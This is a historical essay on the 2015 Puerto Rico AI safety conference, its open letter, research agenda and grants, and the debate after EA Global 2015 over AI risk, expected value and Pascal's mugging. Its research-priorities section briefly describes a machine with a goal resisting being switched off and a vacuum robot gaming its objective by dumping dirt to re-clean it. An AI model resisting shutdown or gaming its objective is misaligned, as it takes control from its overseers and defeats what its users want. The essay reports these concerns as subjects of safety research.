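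The Future of Life Institute's stated mission is still broad. Its *Our mission* page gives the aim as steering "transformative technology" away from extreme large-scale risks, and includes biotechnology alongside AI. On its website, however, the institute now calls itself the world's oldest and largest AI think tank, although MIRI is fourteen years older.

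## The Puerto Rico conference of January 2015

Seven months after its launch at MIT, the Future of Life Institute brought together leading AI researchers and people who had been warning about where AI research might lead. The conference, "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges", ran from 2 to 5 January 2015 in San Juan, Puerto Rico, and had 79 participants, according to the institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016). It led to an open letter, a research agenda and a $10 million gift from Elon Musk. Some participants regard it as the point when AI safety became a respectable subject for AI researchers.

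### How the organisers set it up

The Future of Life Institute held the meeting by invitation only, admitted no journalists, applied the Chatham House rule, and did not announce the event until it was over. According to its page *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), the aim was to encourage candid discussion. Researchers had some reason to be careful in public. *The Doomsday Invention* (Khatchadourian, 2015), a New Yorker profile of Bostrom, reported his view that academics had avoided the subject because they did not want to be mistaken for cranks. The meeting's rules also limit what outsiders can learn about it. The institute's page has slides for thirteen of the seventeen talks, but none for those by Hassabis and Musk, and nothing from the panel discussions.

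The scientific committee had eleven members. Russell and Peter Norvig of Google had written the field's standard textbook, and Horvitz and Selman had chaired the sceptical AAAI panel. Francesca Rossi was president of the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI), and Murray Shanahan was professor of cognitive robotics at Imperial College London. The other members were DeepMind's three founders (Hassabis, Legg and Mustafa Suleyman), Tegmark and the economist Brynjolfsson. Nine of the eleven worked in AI, whereas none of the five panellists at MIT had been an AI researcher. It would have been hard to dismiss warnings from this committee as coming from people who did not understand the technology. No member came from MIRI or FHI, although the Future of Humanity Institute (2015) recorded that one of its staff had helped to organise the conference and written its technical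 agenda.

Tallinn paid for the meeting and CSER helped to organise it, as CSER (2015) mentioned when it announced Musk's gift. The meeting was fairly cheap, as the Future of Life Institute spent only about $145,000 on conferences that year, mainly this one, or 5 per cent of its $2.9 million for the year.

### The five sessions

The programme had five three-hour sessions. A typical session began with a few 20-minute talks and ended with a panel discussion.

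| Time | Session | Speakers |
|---|---|---|
| 3 January, morning | Overview | Ryan Calo, Erik Brynjolfsson, Richard Sutton, Stuart Russell |
| 3 January, late afternoon | Optimizing the economic impact of AI | Andrew McAfee, James Manyika, Michael Osborne |
| 4 January, morning | Creating human-level AI: how and when? | Demis Hassabis, Dileep George, Tom Mitchell |
| 4 January, late afternoon | Intelligence explosion: science or fiction? | Nick Bostrom, Bart Selman, Jaan Tallinn, Elon Musk |
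| 5 January, morning | Law and ethics | Joshua Greene, Heather Roff Perkins, David Vladeck |

The overview had one talk on each of the conference's four themes: law, economics, the prospects for human-level AI, and the long-term future. The economics session was about how to gain the wealth that AI might create while limiting the damage to the labour market. McAfee had discussed the same question at MIT. According to the Future of Humanity Institute, Osborne, an Oxford machine learning researcher, presented joint work with Carl Frey on how automation would affect employment.

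On the second morning the speakers discussed whether anyone would build human-level AI, when, and by what route. One possible route was whole brain emulation, copying the workings of a particular brain in software. Two of the three speakers were trying to build human-level AI themselves, Hassabis at DeepMind and George at a Californian company called Vicarious. The third, Mitchell, had sat on the AAAI panel in 2009. Later in 2015 he told Khatchadourian that he no longer felt, as he had 25 years earlier, that there were "gaping holes" in what the field knew. Sutton, a Canadian computer scientist, put the chance of human-level AI by 2030 at 25 per cent and the chance that it would never arrive at 10 per cent.

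The organisers asked participants to leave questions about machines' goals, and about what would follow human-level AI, until the afternoon. This let people discuss whether such AI was feasible without first agreeing on whether it was dangerous. The afternoon session was the only one wholly about superintelligence. Its speakers had disagreed, at least in the past. Selman had co-chaired a panel that doubted there would be an intelligence explosion, and Bostrom had just written a book about the idea. The panellists were Yudkowsky, Legg, Shanahan and Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist who had popularised the term "singularity". The organisers had asked them to consider whether people could contain a superintelligent machine and whether "friendly AI" was possible.

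Tegmark told Khatchadourian that someone had advised him to put Valium in the drinks to prevent fistfights, but that people were ready to listen to one another by the time Bostrom's session began. The timetable may have helped, since the guests had by then spent most of two days together, including more than two hours each afternoon for walks, games and informal discussion on the beach.

The last session was about legal responsibility, and its organisers gave driverless cars as an example. If such cars halved the 32,000 annual road deaths in the United States, nobody could identify the 16,000 people they had saved, but the families of the other 16,000 victims could sue the manufacturers. The session also covered the ethics of military and financial systems. Greene studied the psychology of moral judgement, and Roff Perkins worked on autonomous weapons. AAAI president Thomas Dietterich and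 Google general counsel Kent Walker joined the panel.

Every session was about AI, whereas the lectures at Oxford in 2008 had also covered pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. The institute had dropped the other technologies, but superintelligence's share of the programme was about the same as at MIT. It had one session in five in Puerto Rico, or three hours out of fifteen, and one speaker in five at MIT. Five of the seventeen talks, or 29 per cent, were on superintelligence if Russell's overview of the long-term future is included. The rest of the time went to jobs, law, and the routes to human-level AI.

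### An open letter that sceptics could sign

Russell, Tegmark and Daniel Dewey of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) wrote the first drafts of an open letter and a longer document of the same title on research priorities. An FHI researcher recalled that the letter circulated at the conference. By 11 January, more than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed it, according to CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015).

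The letter is short and optimistic. The signatories wrote that the potential benefits of AI were huge and might include an end to disease and poverty. They recommended more research to make AI systems "robust and beneficial", and explained that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". The letter mentions only "potential pitfalls" and does not use the words "risk", "danger" or "superintelligence". It is much milder than the article that Russell and Tegmark signed in The Independent eight months earlier.

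The letter was acceptable both to engineers who wanted driverless cars to brake reliably and to people who expected a superintelligence to kill everybody, and people from both groups signed it. AI Magazine, the journal of AAAI, reprinted it as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) with the names of the earliest signatories. They include Bostrom and Yudkowsky, as well as Yann LeCun of Facebook, who doubted that AI would ever want to harm anyone, and Oren Etzioni of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, who dismissed the fear of intelligent machines as a "Frankenstein complex". LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the leading figures in deep learning, all signed. Deep learning trains large networks of simple units to find patterns in data, and it had produced most of AI's recent successes.

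### The research priorities

The longer document, which Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, presented in its final form, begins with the near future. Its three authors asked for research on which jobs machines would take over and in what order, on whether existing law could handle accidents with autonomous vehicles, and on whether governments could define autonomous weapons precisely enough to ban them. They then divided the technical work into four problems:

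- Verification means proving that a system has the properties its designers specified.
- Validity means making sure that a system which meets its specification does not also do something unwanted.
- Security means preventing outsiders from manipulating the system.
- Control means keeping people able to correct the system once it is running.

The difference between verification and validity matters because a system can behave badly even when the proof about it is perfect. A proof about an AI system has the form "if the environment satisfies these assumptions, the behaviour will satisfy these requirements". The system can still behave badly if the assumptions are false. A proof that a car always stops in time might assume a dry road. It can also behave badly if the designers chose the wrong requirements. In an example from Russell and Norvig's textbook, a robot vacuum cleaner instructed to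 clean up as much dirt as possible can do very well by endlessly dumping its dirt on the floor and cleaning it up again. Its designers should have asked for a clean floor. No proof can catch this kind of error, because nobody has a formal definition of "desirable" to check the requirements against.

In the second half of the document, Russell and colleagues applied the same four headings to systems that might one day surpass people at most mental tasks. Verification becomes harder if a system can rewrite itself, because Gödel's incompleteness theorem prevents a formal system from proving, in the obvious way, that another system much like itself is reliable. Validity becomes harder because nobody can write down everything people care about. One possible remedy is inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers people's preferences from their behaviour. Under the heading of control,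 Russell and colleagues addressed the central worry of Bostrom's book and called for work on "corrigible" systems, which would not resist being corrected or switched off.

The document covered the whole argument about superintelligence, but in conditional terms. It argued that if there was a "non-negligible" chance of such systems in the foreseeable future, some research on them was worthwhile now, just as people insure their homes although a fire is unlikely. It acknowledged that researchers' estimates of that chance varied widely. It also quoted the AAAI panel's "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, and suggested that new work could "extend or critique" what MIRI had done. This partly answers the reader who had asked, after the MIT launch, whether the institute would work with people who disagreed with MIRI. The document also rejected the charge that its agenda was "anti-AI".

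The comparison with home insurance is only partly persuasive. A homeowner knows roughly how often houses burn down and that the policy will pay out. Nobody knew how likely superintelligence was, or whether research done in 2015 would help with machines that nobody could yet describe. A low probability is enough to justify the research only if the research would help, and the sceptics disputed that it would.

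People who signed the letter therefore agreed only that research on reliable and beneficial AI was worthwhile, a much weaker claim than that AI might end humanity. The number of signatures is an even poorer guide to what AI researchers thought, because the signatories included artists, film-makers and health-care workers. The total had reached nearly 7,000 by the time AI Magazine went to press, and 8,600 by the institute's count for 2015. The signatures of the field's leaders are better evidence, though only of agreement with the letter's limited claim.

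The document was still in use as a research agenda five years later, when *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) described many of its own research directions as approaches to the broader priorities of 2015.

### Musk's gift and the grant round

On 15 January the institute announced that Musk would give $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial. *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (Siegel, 2015) reprinted his explanation: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important." Musk had been warning about AI since the previous year and already advised CSER, so the letter can hardly have persuaded him that AI was a risk, but it did show him that respected scientists might use the money.

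The institute invited proposals and received about 300, requesting about $100 million in total. It invited roughly the top quarter of applicants to submit full proposals by 17 May (Future of Life Institute, 2015). A review panel met in late June, and the institute announced 37 grants at the start of July.

A second donor had joined by then. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making project of the charity evaluator GiveWell and the foundation Good Ventures, had sent a programme officer, Howie Lempel, to Puerto Rico. Lempel reviewed the first proposals with a technical adviser, Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. They concluded that the $6 million of Musk's money available for this round would not cover all the promising work, and Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000. The institute had to spend Musk's money evenly over three years, and two-year projects would leave part of the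 third year's money unused, so Lempel helped rearrange the budgets of about ten projects.

The Future of Life Institute has published different totals for the grant round. Its annual report gives $7.1 million, though the individual awards in that report add up to $6.7 million. Its *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* gives $6.5 million. The table lists some of the awards.

| Recipient | Subject | Award |
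|---|---|---|
| Nick Bostrom, Oxford | A research centre on AI policy, shared with Cambridge | $1,500,000 |
| Stuart Russell, Berkeley | Aligning machines' values with people's | $342,727 |
| Benja Fallenstein, MIRI | Aligning superintelligence with human interests | $250,000 |
| Manuela Veloso, Carnegie Mellon | AI systems that explain their decisions | $200,000 |
| Heather Roff, Denver | Human control of autonomous weapons | $136,918 |
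| Peter Asaro, The New School | Legal liability for harm done by autonomous systems | $116,974 |
| Michael Webb, Stanford | The economic transition to AI | $76,318 |

Dietterich received $200,000 to study what he called "unknown unknowns", situations that a system's designers never thought of. According to the summary in the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*, most AI systems of the time chose the plan with the best expected result, accounting only for uncertainties in their model of the world. Dietterich wanted a system to notice when its surroundings no longer fitted the model, and then to act cautiously and ask people for help. It would first rule out unsafe actions, then look for the best of those left.

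Owain Evans at Oxford received $227,212 to improve how machines infer what people want. Existing methods assumed that people always choose what is best for them, so a machine using these methods would infer that a man who keeps putting off a visit to the dentist does not care about his teeth. Evans proposed algorithms that allow for procrastination and impulsiveness, and planned to compare their inferences with people's own judgements of what they value.

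Only two of the 37 titles contain the word "superintelligence", and together those grants were worth $350,000. Oxford University's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) explained that Bostrom's centre was also about the long-term prospect of AI more capable than people. Adding its grant brings the total to $1.85 million, or 28 per cent of the money, which is close to the subject's share of the talks. This is a minimum, because some projects with more neutral titles also dealt with superintelligence. Owen Cotton-Barratt, for example, received $119,670 to work out how to divide effort between near-term and long-term safety problems. He pointed out that work on the distant problems can wait until more people are available to do it, but that people are naturally short-sighted and may neglect those problems for too long.

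Open Philanthropy was pleased with the panel's decisions, which it thought favoured neither mainstream academics nor the existing safety organisations. But it said that the first proposals included significantly fewer very strong ones than the institute's estimate had suggested. The institute had also told finalists that requests for less than $100,000 were more likely to succeed, which may have contributed to the withdrawal of some strong proposals from leading universities. Open Philanthropy also thought deep learning was under-represented, and only one of the 37 titles refers to deep networks. This was a serious gap, because nearly all of the most capable AI systems since then have used deep learning.

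There was also a possible conflict of interest. Khatchadourian reported that FHI was helping to evaluate the proposals, and its director received by far the largest award. In a later review, Open Philanthropy mentioned that some applicants had been concerned about who sat on the review panel.

### Participants' accounts

Nate Soares, who had just become MIRI's director, gave the most enthusiastic account. In MIRI's *An Astounding Year* (2015) he recalled arriving ready to defend the idea that superintelligent machines were a serious risk. Instead he found a "rapidly-formed consensus" that many challenges lay ahead, and a wish to work on them together. A year earlier, he wrote, fewer than five people in the world had worked full-time on aligning such machines with human interests. He called the conference the turning point and expected some people to look back on it as the birthplace of the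 field. Soares was well placed to judge, but he published this the day before MIRI began its summer fundraiser, which gave him a reason to be upbeat. He was less certain when asked online that year what MIRI would achieve in the next five years. Writing as So8res, he replied that the new interest might turn out to be "a nice fad while it lasted" or might bring billions of dollars into the field.

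FHI was also pleased that the kind of research it had long argued for was receiving "greater attention and acceptance in the AI community". Tegmark wrote in the Future of Life Institute's annual report that the institute had helped "the beneficial AI movement go mainstream" that year. All three sources had wanted AI researchers to take the subject seriously for some time. Veloso and Rossi, two AI researchers who praised the grant programme in the institute's announcement, had both just won grants from it.

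### The doubts of AI researchers

Some prominent researchers remained unconvinced, often objecting that human-level AI was far off. Edward Feigenbaum, an emeritus professor at Stanford, told Khatchadourian that it was ridiculous to discuss such things when AI was "eons away". At a symposium that December, Andrew Ng compared worries about human-level AI to worries about the difficulties of travel to Alpha Centauri (Conn, 2015, *The AI Wars*, Future of Life Institute). Hinton thought that human-level AI would come no sooner than 2070, but he did not find the prospect reassuring, since less intelligent things have a poor record of controlling more intelligent ones.

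Russell answered the objection about timing with a story from physics. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford dismissed getting useful energy from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard read the remark in the newspaper the next day, went for a walk, and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The story shows that a great scientist can be badly wrong about what is impossible. But AI researchers had also made many confident predictions of success that failed, so history alone could not settle the question in 2015. AI has since advanced much faster than Feigenbaum or Hinton expected.

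Etzioni had a better objection. He conceded that the field would one day have to face these questions, and he had explored them himself decades earlier, but he had concluded that the problem was too remote to think about productively. The comparison with home insurance is weak on this point. Legg replied at the December symposium that if society was approaching a change this large, it was better to prepare in advance than to start when good answers were already needed. That is a good reason to try, but it does not show that early research will succeed. Open Philanthropy admitted that the greatest risk to its own grant was that the research might contribute nothing useful.

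LeCun doubted that machines would have the motives that lead people to harm one another. He argued that those drives came from evolution, and he saw no reason to build an instinct for self-preservation into a machine. The research priorities published with the letter he had signed contain a reply. Even without a built-in instinct, a machine trying to finish a task would have a reason to avoid being switched off, because it could not finish the task once it was off. This reply assumes that future systems will plan ahead in pursuit of a goal, which a system that only labels photographs does not do. The two sides were therefore partly disagreeing about what kind of machine people would build.

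Ng also thought unemployment was the bigger challenge, though he was glad that somebody was studying the ethics of AI and did not want to do it himself. Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, replied that people needed to prepare for better AI of every kind, since security problems had already appeared. Conn judged that by the end of the year many researchers were still not worried, but most agreed it was better to consider safety early.

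### Whether the meeting made AI safety respectable

The grant round is the best evidence that the meeting made a difference. Open Philanthropy described it as the first set of grants explicitly meant to draw mainstream academics into the subject, and about 300 teams applied at short notice. Musk gave the money after attending the conference and cited the letter as his reason. Without the meeting, there would probably have been no such programme in 2015.

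The grants also reached people who had not been in Puerto Rico, but at least fourteen of the 37 lead recipients had attended, judging by the group photograph and the biographies in the Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI* (2015). Their awards came to $3.6 million, just over half of the total. Some of the other recipients may already have been doing similar work. Research on verifying software, for instance, is much older than the conference, and Open Philanthropy thought it fairly likely that some projects would have found money elsewhere. So the rise from fewer than five full-time researchers to 37 funded teams partly reflects a broader definition of the field.

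It is harder to show that the conference changed researchers' minds. The organisers chose the guests, and people who thought the subject absurd were probably less likely to accept an invitation. Opinion had also been shifting before the conference. Khatchadourian attributed much of the change since the AAAI panel to deep learning, which from about 2010 had quickly solved problems that researchers had expected to take decades. Selman gave a similar explanation. *Superintelligence* had come out six months earlier, and Horvitz had already announced his hundred-year study.

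The institute's annual report lists the first AAAI workshop on AI and ethics among the results of the conference. The conference cannot have prompted the planning of the workshop, because AAAI held its 2015 meeting in late January and workshop organisers call for papers months in advance. The December symposium where Ng, LeCun and Legg argued is a stronger example. It was part of one of the main machine learning conferences, and Richard Mallah, a volunteer for the institute who had helped organise the Puerto Rico meeting, also helped organise the symposium.

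The concerns that became respectable were also broader than those Bostrom had been writing about. According to Khatchadourian, most of the researchers who now took an interest were working on privacy, unemployment, weapons or driverless cars. Bostrom was dismayed and told him that these nearer problems might crowd out the long-term ones, but that it might still be useful to build bridges to these groups.

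## Effective Altruism Global at Google in summer 2015

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a charity in Oxford, held Effective Altruism Global at Google's Quad campus in Mountain View, California, from 31 July to 2 August 2015. Every session at the Puerto Rico conference seven months earlier had been about AI, but this programme also included people who worked on poverty and farm animals, which raised the question of whether AI mattered more than problems such as malaria. Dylan Matthews, a journalist at Vox, left worried that AI was crowding out the other causes, and the argument his article started was still going on in 2026.

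### The programme and the panel

More than 800 people applied and over 400 attended, according to an attendee's report for HuffPost. The first such gathering, in 2013, had brought 60 people together in a house in California. The organisers chose an equal mix of committed members, looser affiliates and newcomers, and about a fifth of the participants came from outside the United States. *Save the date for EA Global in August* also announced conferences in Melbourne and Oxford, with the Oxford one at the business school where the Future of Humanity Institute had held its 2008 meeting. CEA ran 24 of these conferences in ten years, according to its *10 Years of EA Global*.

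The event covered a wide range of causes. HuffPost's preview, *Elon Musk To Address 'Nerd Altruists' At Google HQ*, listed topics including farm animals, criminal justice reform and unconditional cash grants to very poor people in Africa. One of the speakers, Matt Wage, practised "earning to give", taking a well-paid job to donate much of the salary. He had given away more than $100,000 in his first year on Wall Street, about half of his pre-tax income. An attendee from Animal Charity Evaluators found animal advocacy well represented among speakers and participants. Jacquelline Fuller, the head of Google's philanthropic arm, gave a keynote that covered a project to find poor households by looking for thatched roofs in Google Earth.

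Jeff Kaufman made the case for working on global poverty in a talk he posted on his blog as *Why Global Poverty?* (2015). He said he had expected to be on a panel through his own mistake. About two hours beforehand, he learned that he was giving a talk, and he skipped lunch to write it.

The main event was a panel on AI with Bostrom, Musk, Russell and Soares. The organisers scheduled nothing else at the same time, and even the overflow room had only standing space left. One organiser later said that they had also tried to get Bill Gates, and that they could not have got anyone else in global poverty as famous as Musk. If so, the panel's prominence owed a good deal to Musk's fame and is weak evidence of how the organisers ranked the causes.

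Musk told the audience that AI was the biggest existential risk he could see "by a fairly significant margin", and that researchers were racing towards superintelligence without asking what would happen if they succeeded. Russell closed by saying he wanted AI researchers to take it for granted that their purpose was to build systems that benefit people, just as doctors take it for granted that theirs is to heal patients. All four panellists already believed that the danger deserved much more work, and none was a former sceptic like Selman, who had spoken in Puerto Rico.

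### Matthews's criticism

In Vox's *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* (2015), Matthews credited effective altruism with saving lives, pushing philanthropy towards evidence, and taking the suffering of farm animals seriously, but he worried about its direction. The movement had begun mostly as a fight against global poverty, he wrote, and was now "becoming more and more about funding computer science research" to prevent an AI apocalypse. Several attendees told him that global poverty was a "rounding error" by comparison. He called the AI panel the "most hyped event" of the weekend, a phrase that The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Has Effective Altruism Lost Its Focus on Real Problems?* (2015) quoted.

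He suspected that the participants' backgrounds explained this. The movement was very white, very male and full of people from the technology industry, and the computer science majors had, as he put it, convinced each other that the best way to save the world was to do computer science research. He also disliked the enthusiasm for "meta-charity", or giving to organisations that promote effective giving. Taken too far, he argued, it produces a movement good at expanding itself but not necessarily at helping anyone. The enthusiasm was so widespread that even Kaufman concluded in his talk that building the movement was the highest priority, with global poverty as the best direct use of money alongside it.

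Matthews was unsure whether anyone could build a machine of human-level intelligence, whether intelligence alone would give it power over people, and what it would mean for a machine to be "friendly". He also feared that trying to reduce the risk might do harm, since it was hard to think of any approach other than more AI research, which could bring the catastrophe closer. When he raised such doubts with attendees, many replied that even a tiny chance of reducing the risk was worth more than all the good that poverty relief could do. He spent much of the article on this reply.

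### The arithmetic of astronomical stakes

The calculation starts from the number of people who might live in the future. About 108 billion people had lived by 2015. If humanity lasts another 50 million years on current trends, the total will be about 3 quadrillion, and those 108 billion will make up 0.0036 per cent of it. Boing Boing (2015) reprinted this passage with a joke about the Terminator films. Matthews then turned to a much larger estimate from Bostrom's 2013 paper on existential risk. If people learn to travel between stars and run emulations of human brains on computers, the future could contain 10^54 years of human life. Bostrom gave this estimate "a mere 1% chance of being correct", and considered reducing existential risk by one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point.

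| Step | Figure |
|---|---|
| Possible future life-years | 10^54 |
| The same in lives of 100 years | 10^52 |
| Expected lives, given a 1% chance that the estimate is right | 10^50 |
| Cut in the probability of existential catastrophe | 10^-20 |
| Expected lives saved | 10^30 |

Bostrom himself valued the cut at "a hundred billion times as much as a billion human lives", or 10^20 lives, which is a ten-billionth of what these inputs give. The difference doesn't affect the argument, because both figures are far larger than the number of people any aid programme could reach.

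HuffPost's preview cites an estimate that the Against Malaria Foundation saves a child's life for every $3,340, so a $1,000 donation for malaria nets saves about 0.3 lives. With 10^50 expected lives at stake, the same $1,000 does more good in AI safety if it lowers the risk by more than 3 × 10^-51. Nobody can measure a probability that small, so in practice the calculation will favour AI safety whatever the evidence, unless the donation achieves nothing or makes matters worse.

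This was close to Matthews's complaint. He imagined a $1,000 donation to MIRI that cuts the risk by 10^-17, and another that cuts it by a decimal with dozens more zeros after the point. With 10^52 lives at stake, the first saves 10^35 lives and the second less than a trillionth of a life. He had no faith that anyone understood AI well enough to tell which figure was right, and thought the probabilities were "literally just made up".

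The same 10^52 lives are at stake whether AI, a virus or an asteroid causes extinction. The size of the future can explain why someone would put extinction ahead of poverty, but not why they would put AI ahead of engineered pandemics. AI tied for first at the extinction threshold in the 2008 survey, but that ranking came from people's estimates of how likely each disaster was, which can't be derived from the number of future lives.

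### Pascal's mugging

Matthews illustrated the problem by imagining a wizard who says that humanity will go extinct unless someone gives him $10 for a magic spell. Almost everyone would refuse. But if the listener allows a 10^-17 per cent chance that the wizard is telling the truth, and 10^52 lives are at stake, the $10 saves at least 10^32 lives in expectation. By the attendees' reasoning, the listener ought to pay. Ball (2021) reprinted this passage with approval in *My expected value is bigger than yours*.

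The puzzle is known as Pascal's mugging, after Blaise Pascal's argument that people should bet on God's existence because the possible reward is infinite. The mugger only has to promise a finite reward large enough to outweigh the listener's disbelief. If the listener becomes a thousand times more doubtful, the mugger can promise a million times as many lives, and the expected value goes up. Someone who always follows expected value can therefore be exploited by whoever makes the most extravagant claim.

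One response is to put an upper limit on how much any outcome can be worth. Another is to assume that a claim's probability falls at least as fast as its stakes grow, so that a promise to save 10^52 people is far harder to believe than one to save ten. A third is to ignore probabilities below some threshold, but people sensibly insure against unlikely disasters, and any cut-off looks arbitrary.

### Carey's reply

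Ryan Carey answered Matthews point by point in *A response to Matthews on AI Risk* (2015). He pointed out that Pascal's mugging came from Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, who had presented it as an unsolved puzzle and not as advice. MIRI had rejected this kind of argument years before. In Carey's view, the case for AI safety did not need such an argument, because the chance of doing some good was not tiny. The median AI researcher gave even odds of human-level AI by some date between 2035 and 2050, and Matthews had offered only a paragraph of reasons for doubt. Carey argued that someone who is merely uncertain should put the probability nearer to 50 per cent than to 10^-50.

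That last step goes too far. Uncertainty about whether human-level AI is possible may be a good reason to put that probability somewhere in the middle. But the probability that a particular $1,000 prevents a catastrophe depends on many things all going right, and being unsure about each of them does not bring the result anywhere near a half. A commenter under Carey's post asked for evidence that human-level AI would lead to superintelligence, and that anyone had a credible chance of improving the outcome. Carey replied that AI already surpassed people in a growing number of fields. He found the second request harder to meet, and admitted that none of the organisations' achievements so far showed how to make a friendly AI.

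His main point still holds, however, and simple arithmetic supports it without counting any future people. At $3,340 per life, Musk's $10 million would have saved about 3,000 children if spent on malaria nets. About seven billion people were alive, so the gift would save as many lives on average if it cut the chance of human extinction by one in 2.3 million. Political campaigning involves similarly small chances. Carey quoted Rob Wiblin, another speaker at the conference, who estimated that a campaign volunteer has between a one in 100,000 and a one in 10 million chance of swinging an American presidential election. People argue about whether campaigning is worthwhile, but Wiblin had never heard anyone dismiss it just because a small chance was multiplied by a large benefit. In 2015 it was very uncertain whether Musk's grants could reduce the risk of extinction that much, but researchers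 could at least argue about it from what they knew of AI.

Carey also said that the argument holds even if future people count for less than living ones. If each of the next twelve generations were as large as the present one and mattered only a tenth as much, together they would still matter more than everyone now alive.

He was asked about the worry that safety research might hasten disaster, and answered that the aim was to advance safety faster than raw capability. He said there were also other things to do, such as forecasting, talking to politicians and persuading researchers, and he thought it would be very odd if every one of these made matters worse.

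As for self-interest, he complained that critics called people who warned about AI uninformed if they were not computer scientists and self-serving if they were. Yudkowsky had originally wanted to build AI before he turned to making it safe, Bostrom had come from philosophy, and Russell had been an AI professor for years before he took the danger seriously. This is a fair defence of the leaders, since none of them had simply promoted the work he was already doing. It is less convincing for the crowd at Google, because people who come to a movement from one profession can overrate the problems their profession can solve without being selfish. Tyler Alterman, the conference's president, told HuffPost that Google probably had more effective altruists than any other company, and that programmers and financiers were already used to thinking about how to optimise things.

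### "Stop Adding Zeroes"

Scott Alexander's Slate Star Codex post *Stop Adding Zeroes* addressed only the small probabilities. Alexander agreed that Pascal's mugging was on shaky philosophical ground, but wrote that the AI risk movement neither depended on it nor used it very often. He objected to the smaller of Matthews's two numbers, which he counted as 10^-66. To show how small that is, he described a researcher who is about to switch on an unfriendly superintelligence when a tornado, a meteorite and a terrorist bomb all strike in the same second. That day's newspaper reports that Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders have tied in the presidential election and that the researcher has won the lottery for the second week running. Alexander multiplied the separate probabilities and got 10^-65, ten times the chance that Matthews had thought reasonable for a donation to MIRI.

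This rules out 10^-66 and any attempt to escape the conclusion by adding zeros. The break-even figure of 3 × 10^-51 is nearly as absurd. But Alexander's example covers only the chance that a donation prevents a catastrophe. The case for donating depends on that chance minus the chance that the donation helps cause one. If safety research might also speed up AI, the two chances could nearly cancel out, or the net effect could be negative, without anyone having to believe in something as unlikely as the tornado. Matthews had raised this possibility, and Carey's reply addresses it more directly than Alexander's.

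Alexander also argued that the case for protecting future people did not depend on AI, since astronomers can estimate the yearly chance of a giant asteroid strike, and it is far higher than 10^-66. He said effective altruism was founded on the idea that when a calculation gives a strange answer, one should at least consider trusting it. That was how its members came to fund worm treatments in Africa and worry about chickens, a cause Matthews himself supported. Alexander thought that nothing would be left of the movement if people could adjust the numbers until they matched their first instinct. He did not fully follow the calculation himself, however. He gave less than a third of his donations to work on existential risk, admitted that he could not justify this, and called it an exception for the sake of his sanity.

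### Readers who sided with Matthews

Both replies drew comments from people who thought Matthews had been treated unfairly. One commenter, who had been at the conference, reminded Carey that Matthews had attributed the tiny-probability argument to attendees, not to MIRI, and confirmed having heard it there too. So Carey and Alexander were probably right about the organisations, and Matthews was probably right about what people told him between sessions. The commenter thought Matthews was objecting that the case for donating now rested on assumptions with very large margins of error, while some of those who made it dismissed every other cause. The commenter did not think he meant that people should give up in the face of uncertainty. But the commenter agreed with Carey that the charge of self-interest was unfair, because one could make the same charge against people who worked on animals or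 poverty.

Another reader distrusted the surveys that Carey had cited, because past predictions of human-level AI had been wildly inaccurate. Deiseach, a regular commenter at Slate Star Codex, objected to neglecting millions of people living in poverty for the sake of billions who might never exist. Carey's point about twelve generations does not address this, because Deiseach objected to weighing possible people against actual ones at all.

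### Was AI crowding out poverty?

Staff of the Centre for Effective Altruism published a much more conciliatory reply. They accepted that the movement could be self-congratulatory and needed to become more diverse, but rejected the "rounding error" remark outright. They wrote that nobody could defend dismissing the suffering of poor people, and that even someone who cares mainly about the distant future has reason to reduce poverty, because healthier and better-educated people make societies more stable and productive. They said that people who focused on AI were a minority and that the movement, which the Centre called a big tent, had room for them. They also pointed out that Fuller, who directed about $100 million a year in grants for Google, had spoken just before the AI panel.

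The funding figures support them. GiveWell moved $28 million to its recommended charities in 2014, nearly three times Musk's gift for AI research. There is also no sign that Musk would otherwise have spent that gift on malaria nets.

But Matthews had a better case about attention and enthusiasm, which were his main subject. Other participants recalled that the people who called poverty a rounding error were a vocal minority, but that interest in AI was high throughout the conference. Someone who attended the Oxford conference later that month, and cared little about AI at the time, noticed no such problem there. This may be because people who want to work on AI tend to move to the San Francisco Bay Area and then attend conferences there. If so, Matthews described one weekend accurately but generalised too quickly to the whole movement.

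Journalists could report freely on everything at the 2015 conference. In his April 2026 essay, *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews wrote that this rule changed for all later events because of his article.

### Matthews's reassessment in 2026

In the same essay, Matthews wrote that it was now "extremely, extremely obvious" that he had been wrong. He had given too little weight to a technology that did not yet exist, while several people he met that weekend had committed their careers to it. Chris Olah, then at Google, later helped found the study of what happens inside neural networks and co-founded Anthropic. Amanda Askell, then a philosophy student, became responsible for the personality of Anthropic's model Claude. Buck Shlegeris, then a software engineer at PayPal, founded the safety organisation Redwood Research.

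He blamed a distaste for anything that seemed futuristic. He also blamed the assumption that if AI were so important, banks, insurers and mainstream computer scientists would be preparing for it, and the scientists would be issuing big joint statements about the dangers. The leaders of deep learning had in fact signed the open letter from Puerto Rico in January 2015, but it was mildly worded, which may be why a journalist looking for a warning didn't recognize it as one.

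Matthews withdrew his dismissal of AI's importance. He said explicitly that his mistake was not that he had failed to share the others' exact view of the dangers or of where AI ranks among causes, since they disagreed with one another about both. He still thought speculation about the future was full of difficulties, and was extremely sceptical of forecasts that the economy would grow by 30 per cent a year. He did not revisit the argument from tiny probabilities or the charge that computer scientists had favoured their own field. The arrival of powerful AI could hardly settle either. It shows that the chance of powerful AI was never tiny, which supports Carey, but not whether a chance of 10^-20 should ever guide a donation.

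In *Revisiting "Why Global Poverty"* (2022), Kaufman had already reread his talk and was unhappy with how he had treated existential risk.

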